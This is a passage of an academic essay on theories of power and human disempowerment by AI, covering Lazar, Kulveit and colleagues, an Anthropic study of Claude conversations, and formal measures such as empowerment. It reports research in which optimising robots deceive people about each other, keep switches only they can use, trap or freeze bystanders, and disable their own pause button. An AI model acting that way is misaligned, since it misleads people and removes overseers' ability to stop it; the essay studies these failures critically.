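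Republican political philosophers, who define freedom as not being subject to a master, have long insisted on this difference. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) describes a Roman tradition in which people with a master lacked freedom however much latitude the master gave them. Pettit reports that Kolodny prefers to object to subordination, or being someone's inferior, rather than to a loss of freedom. They disagree about what is wrong with having a master, but on both views it remains wrong even when the master allows many options.

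An ability theorist can describe the difference in terms of the dissidents' own abilities by filling in Abizadeh's fourth place. Both dissidents can publish, but only one can publish *despite the resistance of her government*. To fill this in, however, we have to know whose resistance to ask about, which means looking at what other people can do to her. Even then, the description can miss a government's power over a dissident it could not stop from publishing, because the government might still be able to talk her out of wanting to publish.

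## Rising human abilities and falling human control in AI research (2024–2026)

Writers on AI have drawn on this debate to ask what people might lose as machines make them more capable. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) cited Dowding, Morriss and Pansardi for the distinction between power-to and power-over, and argued that the two raise different moral questions. The title refers to automated systems through which some people determine what others may know, what they may have and which options they get. Examples include search engines and the software banks use to decide who gets a loan.

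### Fair shares and rightful authority

Lazar treats power-to as a good that a society can distribute more or less fairly, like income. He thinks it is generally purely good for people to gain the power to do harmless things. AI mostly empowers people who have access to it, who tend to be well off already, though a language model may also help someone who could never afford professional advice. On this view, AI's effects on power-to raise familiar questions about how to distribute it fairly and how to keep people from gaining the power to do harm.

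Power-over is different because people can object to it even when the holder uses it well. During the Covid-19 pandemic, smartphone apps could warn people that they had been near someone infected. Health authorities might have wanted to combine the apps with human contact tracing, at some cost to privacy. But the apps worked properly on iPhones and Android phones only through a system that Apple and Google had built, and the two companies chose a design that ruled out that combination. Lazar objects that the choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies struck the right balance between privacy and public health. In his view, people who hold power over others must pursue justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the authority to decide.

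Giving everyone an equally good app would not answer this objection, so Lazar at least implicitly rejects the evaluative reduction. His account is still compatible with the classificatory reduction because it compares abilities. He says A has power over B when A *can* significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs and desires and B can't do the same to A.

The bookkeeper's case shows that the two sets of questions are hard to separate, since she could not have gained power-to from her AI assistant without the provider gaining some power over her. Lazar observes that the more people rely on automated systems, the more of their choices these systems can influence. If so, a gain in power-to may have drawbacks even when people use it only for harmless things.

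Lazar judges how much power-over matters by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and robust A's effects on B are. Suppose a car lender used to penalise one missed payment in five, because chasing borrowers was expensive, and now has software that disables the car every time. A missed payment is then five times as likely to be penalised, so the lender has more power over the borrower even if the penalty is no harsher. Scope is how much of B's life A can affect. The lender controls only the car, whereas an assistant that someone consults about work, health and marriage has much wider scope. Concentration is how many people A has power over. Courts in several American jurisdictions have used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend, so the head of the company that makes it can influence thousands of bail decisions. Before such programs existed,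 nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts.

A small power over each of many people can also add up to a large power over the whole group. Suppose ten million voters split evenly between two parties, and a chatbot persuades 4 in every 1,000 supporters of one party to switch. The other party gains 20,000 voters and wins by 40,000 votes. Researchers who studied any one voter would find that the chatbot had almost no power over her.

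In all these cases, people or companies hold the power and use software to exercise it. Lazar thinks an AI system can also hold power itself. In his view, a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect that person, could have done otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. It does not have to be conscious or morally responsible for what it does. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems with such power.

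Lazar's last condition makes these examples less clear than he suggests. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) locates power over such interactions in how they are arranged, whatever the AI may be. Current AI companions cannot resist intervention by their provider, which can remake a companion while the relationship formally continues. If the provider changes a companion's personality, the provider, not the companion, has exercised power over the user. But nobody at the company chooses the words an assistant uses to answer a user's question about her marriage. The provider has effective control only over what it could notice and correct in time. Where it lacks that control, Lazar's case for treating the assistant as a holder of power is stronger.

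### Why institutions have needed people

Lazar starts from the relation between someone who holds power and someone subject to it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) instead ask why the institutions that affect everyone have served people as well as they have. They think this is partly because people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because economies, cultures and states have needed people in order to function.

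Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas benefit from supplying it. They benefit because she pays them, probably with money she earned by working. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of the country's output goes to labour. Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and they have tended to be less responsive to their citizens.

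AI weakens this dependence. If machines do most of the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies can neglect its citizens' education without losing revenue, and one with automated police does not need to worry about mutiny. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions will lose business to a rival whose AI systems decide faster and better, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection is more about how likely the outcome is than whether it would be a loss of power.

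People stand to lose both power and what Dowding called luck. Abizadeh's test, whether people would still get their way if they wanted something else, separates the two. If coffee drinkers came to prefer tea, firms would sell them tea, so consumers as a group have power over what firms produce. Kulveit and colleagues trace public education partly to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A government with that motive would have built schools even if most parents had wanted their children to work in the fields, so parents who did want schools were lucky. If AI removes that motive, parents who want schools will have to rely on whatever power they have.

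### Growing richer with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. In the relative kind, people keep or increase their wealth but lose influence compared with AI systems.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units in a year, of which people control 90 and automated firms control 10. A generation later it produces 1,000 units a year, and people control 200 of them. If prices have not changed, people can buy more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%.

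Whether people have gained power-to depends on the outcome. They can take more holidays and afford better medicine. But the automated firms' budget has grown from a ninth of theirs to four times theirs, so people will probably lose if both bid for the same stretch of coast. In Dowding's auction, too, what a bidder could buy depended on what the others could spend. An ability theorist can therefore recognize relative disempowerment as long as the list of abilities includes what people can achieve against competition, since a list of what each household can consume would show only improvement.

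Kulveit and colleagues use different conceptions of power in different passages without saying which. Their general definition describes disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is a lack of power-to. Some of their more extreme scenarios depend on power-over instead.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are richer but direct a shrinking share of resources (power-to, compared with that of AI systems) | People cannot afford necessities (power-to) |
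| Culture | Human art thrives in niches, while AI systems make and select most of what people see (mainly power-to) | AI systems manipulate people and override their judgement (power-over, in Lukes's third dimension) |
| State | Elections continue but change little, and the state can head off any protest (both) | The state treats citizens as threats to manage (power-over) |

They illustrate the relative loss in culture with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and spread it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states that surround them. Someone who counted only what these artists can make would conclude that their power had grown.

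We can see what is wrong with absolute disempowerment without a theory of power, because hunger is bad under any theory. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge, since people might reasonably choose it. For example, a clerk who earned $50,000 a year might lose her job to AI and then receive $80,000 a year from the government, funded by taxes on AI firms. She never had any noticeable influence on the economy, and she may think this is an excellent exchange.

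Kulveit and colleagues answer that humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. This is unlikely to persuade the former clerk. She has a better reason to worry in their argument that using the state to make up for people's lost economic power shifts the burden onto the state. She now depends on payments from a government that no longer needs her taxes. It could cut her income and lose little, whereas an employer who cut a good clerk's pay risked losing the clerk. Relative disempowerment therefore matters even to someone who cares only about her standard of living, because it removes one of her protections against absolute disempowerment.

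Like the dissident the dictator has not arrested, she has good opportunities only as long as someone else allows them. A list of her abilities would show this only if it included what she could do *despite her government's resistance*.

### What people give up in conversation

Individual conversations are easier to study than economic changes that have not yet happened. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

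The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose a town is deciding whether to clear a forest for development. An assistant might convince a resident that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature when that isn't her own view. Or she might know what she thinks but, short of time, submit a public comment the assistant drafted that misstates her view.

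Researchers usually can't tell from a transcript what a user values or did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues looked mainly for the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning conversations that could lead to it. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. Confirming a user's delusions or fabricating information would count as severe reality distortion.

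According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Although severe cases are rare, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

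The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted on the assistant's words. They found signs of users acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to come back and tell the chatbot.

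Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. It stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that trained its assistant only to win approval might therefore teach it to mislead people.

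The researchers tested one step of this training, in which developers use *preference models* to decide which behaviour to reinforce. These models score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times and used a standard preference model to select among the answers. Stronger selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. On these prompts, training of this kind did not seem to cause the problem, but it would not have corrected it either.

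The figures are rough. They come from one company's assistant, Claude, and Anthropic's own models rated each conversation in isolation, so the ratings would miss a person's growing dependence on Claude over months. More than 95% of the models' ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could rate a moderate case as severe and still be within that margin. Because only 1 conversation in 1,300 was rated severe, such errors could change the severe rate considerably. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed, its users had changed, or only the mix of users who chose to leave ratings had changed.

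Sharma and colleagues argue that situational disempowerment is "not reducible to diminished agency" and that it concerns outcomes rather than capacities. Someone can get a great deal done on behalf of values that an assistant has pressed on her. The busy resident lost no ability, since she could have written her own comment and still can, but a comment that misrepresents her is now on the record.

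They are right about the busy resident. The case of the resident who thinks the forest is scrubland is less clear, because an ability theorist can say that she has lost the ability to comment in line with her values while she is misinformed. The study is not quite consistent on this point either. It says people can be empowered in a world that disappoints them because what matters is their capacity to sense, evaluate and respond.

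The definition also leaves out most of what earlier theorists meant by power. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as situationally empowered, even though he is locked up. So does the bookkeeper, as long as her assistant tells her the truth and drafts what she means. In the study, dependence on an assistant is only an "amplifying factor", which makes disempowerment more likely but isn't an instance of it. Low rates of situational disempowerment are therefore no evidence that people are keeping control of their institutions. Sharma and colleagues themselves note that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without situational disempowerment.

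In other respects, their findings come close to Lukes's third dimension of power, in which the powerful shape what others believe and want, but here nobody seems to have wanted the result. Anthropic stresses that most of these users were not passive victims of manipulation. They asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Morriss would say that the assistant affected them but nobody *effected* anything. Still, the company can change how its assistant responds, so on Lukes's view it is responsible for what it leaves unchanged.

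### Delegation that people can take back

People often hand over decisions without losing power in any worrying sense. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, and a country lets its central bank set interest rates. Handing decisions to AI is not obviously different, so anyone who warns of gradual disempowerment needs to say when delegation becomes a loss of power.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, judge delegation to AI by whether people can reverse it. Delegation is compatible with human agency as long as people keep effective rights to decide, have an alternative to the system and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. They need not supervise every action or understand every component. Permanent disempowerment occurs when humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and every realistic means of regaining it. Sienicki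 and Sienicki emphasise that this could happen without any disaster, while people remain numerous and prosperous.

They use two quantities to keep present influence separate from the risk of losing it for good. The first, H(t), runs from 0 for no meaningful human agency at time t to 1 for strong influence. The second is a conditional probability:

Q = P(people keep or regain meaningful agency, given a particular hazardous process)

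H can be low while Q is high, or the reverse. Suppose one town has signed a five-year contract that gives an AI company complete control of its water supply. The town has almost no say until the contract ends, so H might be 0.1. But it still employs engineers who could run the system afterward, so Q might be 0.95. A second town can cancel its contract tomorrow, so its H might be 0.8. But its last engineers are about to retire, and no other company sells a compatible system. If the town does nothing, it will soon be unable to cancel in practice, so Q might be only 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, since Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way of measuring either quantity.

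Being able to reverse a decision is an ability, so the ability account can include this distinction. People can easily overestimate this ability because nobody needs it while things go well. The second town would still have the formal right to cancel after the engineers had left. It could test whether it was still able to use that right by running its water supply by hand for a day each year.

The bookkeeper can stop delegating to her assistant whenever she likes, provided she is willing to go back to fewer clients, so her delegation is revocable in the sense that Sienicki and Sienicki care about. But the provider can also cut off her access to the assistant whenever it likes, and this gives the provider power over her.

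Permanence is a sensible test for an existential catastrophe, which is what they are trying to define, but it would be too strict a test for whether anyone has lost something that matters. If people lost control of their governments for eighty years and then regained it, many would have lived their whole lives without it. They would have had a serious complaint, even though humanity recovered.

### Control with nobody in charge

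The water company and the bookkeeper's provider are identifiable holders of power, but much of the writing on gradual disempowerment is about cases without one. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moves to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". In that future, each time officials bypass human judgement, the institutions that exercise it get weaker, until nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge a machine's decision. Kulveit and colleagues add that this kind of shift could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

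Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, when the result is not a foregone conclusion. The last condition excludes luck in Barry's sense, so someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow does not control whether it does. A party can have this kind of control without having control over anyone else. If automated trading makes markets too fast and complicated for pension managers to follow, the managers have lost control of their funds, and perhaps nobody else has gained it.

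This is an ability account, though it uses a different name, and it easily handles cases where no one holds the power. It is harder to say whether anyone has power over the pension managers. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward had already debated the same problem with Lukes in the context of American housing.

Hayward argued that theorists should count social structures, such as laws, norms and institutions, as sources of power. Between the 1930s and the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American homes. Fewer than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans, and the agency favoured segregated neighbourhoods. Officials with power over black families were then easy to identify. By 2008, no federal agency discriminated in this way, but the earlier policy had left white homeowners with a stake in home values in white suburbs.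 Suburbs could also set their own zoning rules and spend their taxes only on their own residents. Families that moved out of the city for better schools meant no harm, but many such moves reduced the city taxes that funded schools for those who stayed.

Hayward argues that people made these arrangements and could change them. Anyone who studies power to criticise it should therefore consider all constraints on freedom that are "significant, inegalitarian, and remediable", whether or not anyone is to blame. Theorists who look only for powerful individuals will miss constraints that no individual imposed, and better-off people can then say the pattern is nobody's fault and leave it alone.

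Lukes agreed that structures limit what people can do, but denied that structures have power. He held that an agent has power only when it can either act or not act, so an official with no alternative is powerless. He thought this distinction mattered because powerful people like to blame the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the constitution made state and local officials the first to respond. A Michigan sheriff sent food, water and a rescue team even though his governor had asked him to wait for a formal request. His example suggests that officials who said they could not act may have had more choice than they claimed.

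Hayward and Lukes end with a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to flatten his house with a tractor. The driver says that he would lose his job if he refused and that another driver would come. His orders come from the bank, which gets its own orders from the East, so he concludes that there may be nobody to shoot.

Lazar sides with Lukes, while accepting that the word "power" fits either use, because we can describe what structures do to people's prospects in other terms, such as the distribution of opportunities, but have no other term for the relation in which one agent has power over another. He adds that structures often explain why one person has power over another, so anyone theorizing about power still has to study them. The lack of another term is a good reason to keep the word "power" for agents, but it doesn't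 show that people's losses matter less when no agent holds power over them.

It is also unclear whether "AI" could be the missing agent. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and the people. Lazar allows that even a set of individuals with no internal organisation can have power over others, but only if it could act differently. Millions of separate AI systems working for competing firms may be no more able to choose a different course together than the families who moved to the suburbs.

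Lukes's approach is more useful at an early stage of gradual disempowerment. He holds that those who could remedy a problem are responsible for it, and to that extent powerful, even if they did not cause it. A company that replaces its staff with AI may truthfully say that it would otherwise go bankrupt. But a legislature could change the rules for all companies, and several governments could do so together. As long as such a remedy exists, governments cannot claim that competition left them no choice.

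Lukes's and Hayward's accounts apply less well once the loss of influence is permanent. If nobody could reverse it, no agent has power in Lukes's sense, though he could still hold earlier governments responsible for letting it happen. Hayward's conditions would not fit either, because the constraint would no longer be remediable and might not be inegalitarian if all human beings had lost their influence equally. Morriss's account fits this case better. His prisoner, Abel, cannot leave the room, however the door came to be shut. Similarly, people who can no longer influence their governments or economies have lost power-to, whoever or whatever caused the loss.

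Steinbeck's farmer wants to know whether anyone is left to appeal to, and a list of lost abilities would not show that. If a bank president had the final say, the farmer could plead with him, sue him or vote for someone who would regulate him. None of this works on a process that nobody directs, so the farmer would need to find people who could change it, if any remain.

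## What formal measures of human power record (2025–2026)

AI researchers have also tried to express human power as a number. They could use it to track whether people are losing power over time, and developers could train an AI system to raise it. The formula matters a great deal for training, because training a system to raise a number does not teach it to avoid losses the number leaves out.

### Empowerment in bits

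Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed an influential measure called *empowerment* in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions determine its future states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Klyubin and his colleagues wanted to measure this kind of preparedness without having to know what the agent wants. Their formula is the same for money in a bank account, rank in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium:

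empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference between them is called mutual information. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over every way of assigning probabilities to the available actions, because it concerns the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it.

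Suppose Nora has a lamp with one button for red and one for green. If she presses each button half the time, the colour is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(S′) is 1 bit. Knowing which button she pressed removes that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Her empowerment would be 0 − 0 = 0 if both buttons turned the lamp red, 1 − 1 = 0 if the lamp changed colour at random whatever she pressed, and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits if each button gave the wrong colour one time in ten. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that an agent that can reliably choose among N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits, so four buttons for four colours would give Nora 2 bits.

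Empowerment measures an ability, whether or not the agent uses it, so Nora has 1 bit even while she is asleep. Her empowerment falls to 0 if someone removes the bulb, so it measures what Morriss called ableness. Salge and colleagues also require that the agent be able to sense its influence, which Morriss did not. If the lamp were in a room Nora never entered, she would have no empowerment over it, although Morriss would say that she could still turn it green.

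The formula has no separate term for other people. Suppose the lamp belongs to a neighbour who could unplug it at any moment but never does. Nora still has 1 bit, the same as if she owned the lamp. Other people affect her empowerment only by actually changing how her buttons control the colours.

### Buttons without labels

Someone can have a lot of empowerment and still be unable to get what they want. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands you a remote control to the universe without telling you what the buttons do. If someone peels the labels off Nora's buttons, the wiring doesn't change, so she still has 1 bit of empowerment. But if she wants green, she has only an even chance of getting it on her first press. Swapping the labels would also leave her empowerment at 1 bit, but she would always get the wrong colour.

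Nora would learn the wiring after one press, so this objection is weaker where people can easily experiment. It is more serious for choices people make only once, such as whether to have an operation, or whose results take decades to appear, such as how to invest a pension.

Knowing what a set of controls does doesn't help a person if none of them affects anything she cares about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that can give a person one of two control panels. She has four possible goals and three turns. On the first panel, she can flip one of seven switches each turn or leave them all alone, but none of the switches affects her goals. With 8 options each turn, she has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or log₂ 512 = 9 bits of empowerment. With the second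 panel, she can go to any one of the four goals on any one of the three turns, or to none of them, which makes only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot trained to maximise her empowerment would give her the first panel, and she would never reach any of her goals.

A software company could similarly offer its customers hundreds of display settings but no say over the price, and each setting would add to their empowerment.

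### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. For each thing a person might want, they ask how likely she would be to get it if she tried. They then combine the answers:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that she reaches goal g, and the sum runs over all the goals she might have. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable options than to gambles. Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment. Applied to Nora's lamp, with red and green as the possible goals, the two measures give these results:

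| Arrangement | Chance of red if she wants red | Chance of green if she wants green | Empowerment (bits) | W (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled buttons that give the wrong colour one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Unlabelled buttons, one press | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| A robot turns the lamp red without asking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With unlabelled buttons, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and log₂ 0.5 = −1, so W gives the result the remote-control example requires. W also scores a robot turning the lamp red without asking higher than a blind choice between red and green. With ζ = 1 the two would tie at 0, but an exponent above 1 scores one certain outcome higher than two even chances. A relational theorist would want to know who chose the colour, which the formula does not record.

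In Heitzig and Potham's model, a robot trained to raise W has a reason to label its buttons and commit itself to the labels, because people expect it to do the worst thing it has not ruled out and can't make good use of a button until they know what it will do. The robot also has a reason not to offer too many options, because people make mistakes. Suppose a diner is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any particular other dish. From a menu of 6, she picks it about 60% of the time and W is 1.09 bits. From a menu of 20, she picks it 28% of the time and W falls to 0.65 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment instead of W would offer as many dishes as it could.

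Measures of empowerment and goal attainment often rank states similarly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal and every action did what it seemed to do. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a score based on goal attainment. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. AI systems trained on the two measures would therefore sometimes prefer different states, even in environments without useless controls.

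Heitzig and Potham tested W in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan divided into squares. A locked door stood between a simulated human and the square it wanted to reach. Only the robot could open the door, and it did not know which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can learn a useful sequence of actions from W alone, but the test was very small and included nobody else whom the robot might have harmed.

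### An AI that gains power by giving it

Heitzig and Potham's mathematical examples give more troubling results. In one, a robot opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls a different part of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a human can read. If each box holds four switches with human-readable labels and six that only the robot can read, the robot hands over the four and keeps the six, since handing over switches the human cannot use would only delay the next box. After five boxes, the human has 20 switches and the robot has 30.

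The human's W has risen with every box, so nothing in the robot's training would count against this. The robot doesn't use its own switches in the basic example, but it does in a variation where it has to flip them before the next box becomes available. Heitzig and Potham suggest research as a realistic parallel, where an AI might tell people everything it discovers but only the AI can understand or use most of it.

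A robot can also do better on Heitzig and Potham's measure by deceiving people. Suppose two people each have one goal, and each can either insist or yield. If both insist, each has a 1 in 6 chance of success. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1 in 3 chance. If both yield, each has a 3 in 4 chance. When each correctly predicts what the other will do, one insists and the other yields. But if the robot convinces each of them that the other will insist, both yield and their combined score goes up, even though the robot has gained power over both by controlling what they believe.

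Heitzig and Potham combine several people's scores into a reward that strongly favours those with the least power. In its simplest version, the robot's reward is the sum of −1/X for each person, where X = 2^W is the effective number of goals that person can reach. Taking someone from two goals to one lowers the reward by 0.5. Giving more goals to someone who already has two or more always adds less than 0.5, so it can never make up for that loss. The rule protects a person's last real choice, but it can give the robot a reason to disable its own pause button.

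Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and 10 without it. A working pause button gives her one more goal, pausing the robot, so the robot's reward rises from −1/100 to −1/101, a gain of about 0.0001 per step. If she presses it, she has 11 goals while the robot is paused, and the reward drops by about 0.08, to −1/11. Heitzig and Potham assume a 1% chance per step that she pauses the robot. The expected loss is about 0.0008 per step, eight times the gain, so the robot gets more reward if it disables the button.

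Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot would usually leave the button working, and would disable it only if she could reach about one goal without the robot. Their assumptions seem to imply a much higher threshold. With the same figures, disabling the button is better than leaving it on whenever she could reach fewer than about 49 goals alone, or when the robot roughly doubles what she can do. The threshold rises further if she becomes more likely to press the button. It is worrying that the robot has the most reason to remove this safeguard when people depend most on the robot and are most inclined to press the button.

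In this example, the pause button limits the robot's power over her, and its value to her depends on what the robot might do to her other 100 goals. Treating the button as one more ability leaves this out, because going from 100 goals to 101 adds 0.014 bits to W whichever goal is added.

W measures ability, although it takes account of what a person knows and how often she makes mistakes. It misses power that the holder does not use, because V(g) depends on what the robot is actually going to do. If Nora's neighbour never unplugs the lamp, Nora's W is 1 bit whether or not he could unplug it. The worst-case assumption about the robot is used only to predict how people will behave. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan for a small chance that it will start acting at random or trying to minimise human power. The robot would then have a reason to leave people less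 dependent on it.

The result also depends on which goals are on the list, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit this by influencing the list. A company also could not calculate W from records of how people use its product, because V(g) includes goals that people never pursued. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a substitute that uses two averages: how often people achieve the goal they were pursuing, and how many of the listed goals a typical interaction satisfies, intended or not. Suppose there are ten possible goals, users achieve theirs 80% of the time, and a typical interaction satisfies two, so a goal picked at random would be satisfied 20% of the time. The outcomes then carry at least 1.2 bits of information about what users wanted, out of a maximum of 3.3.

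A fall in this figure over several years could be an early sign of gradual disempowerment. But like the pluralists' list of who won in New Haven, it records only what happened. Ability can sometimes be tested directly. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending an AI's overseers some decisions they ought to reject, to find out whether they are only rubber-stamping its work.

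### When helping one person costs another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a second simulated human to the gridworld, a bystander whom the assistant was not meant to help. They generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and boxes can block their way. When either reaches its goal, a new one appears elsewhere.

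The 400 layouts fell into four groups of 100, which differed in what the assistant could do. In each layout, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither assistant received any reward or penalty for its effect on the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant to its empowerment with an assistant that moved at random:

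disempowerment = empowerment with the random assistant − empowerment with the trained assistant

The table shows how often the result was positive, meaning that the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
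| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Each figure has a standard error of 2 to 5 percentage points, so the differences between the two columns could easily be chance in the first two rows, but are too large for that in the last two. Since both assistants worked in the same layouts, what developers train an assistant to do evidently matters more when the assistant is more capable.

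Yang and colleagues found several ways bystanders lost empowerment. Assistants that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Others built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it there because moving it would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user.

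The bystander in the corner counts as disempowered because the measure compares the trained assistant with one that moves at random, which would sometimes have shifted the box by accident. The trained assistant did nothing to the bystander, so a comparison with no assistant at all would have shown no harm. Whether the measure's result is fair depends on what the assistant owed the bystander. Lukes would probably say that an agent that could have freed the bystander with little sacrifice is responsible for leaving it trapped, but the formula would give the same result if freeing it had required an enormous sacrifice.

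Bystander disempowerment combines the two accounts. Like Dahl's M, it compares an outcome under one party's influence with the outcome without it. The outcome here is another party's ability, so the measure is also close to Wartenberg's view of power-over as control of someone's options.

However, the measure records only how the assistant uses its power, not how much it has. In the last row of the table, both kinds of assistant could freeze the bystander at any time, yet the rate was 96% for one and 27% for the other. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants in the 27% group had little reason to freeze anyone because, in training, they calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random.

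An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this in another 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. When the assistant was rewarded for both, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached its goals less often. Giving the two equal weight is also a political choice, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and an assistant with many bystanders would have to know what each of them could do.

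The rates are weak evidence of how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The grid has 25 squares, the program that generated the layouts deliberately surrounded the user with boxes, and the measure covers only the next three steps. The simulated humans follow fixed rules, so a bystander cannot complain, bargain or learn to avoid the assistant. Yang and colleagues' procedure for estimating empowerment assumes that everyone, including the trained assistant, moves at random over those three steps, so it captures where the boxes have ended up better than what the assistant is likely to do next. The table also counts small and large losses equally. The experiment does show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's abilities without being instructed to, merely because its training leaves that bystander out.

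### What a person can guarantee

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks whether an AI that only gives advice can take power away from people who are free to ignore it but get out of the habit of doing so. Suppose someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, she follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route herself.

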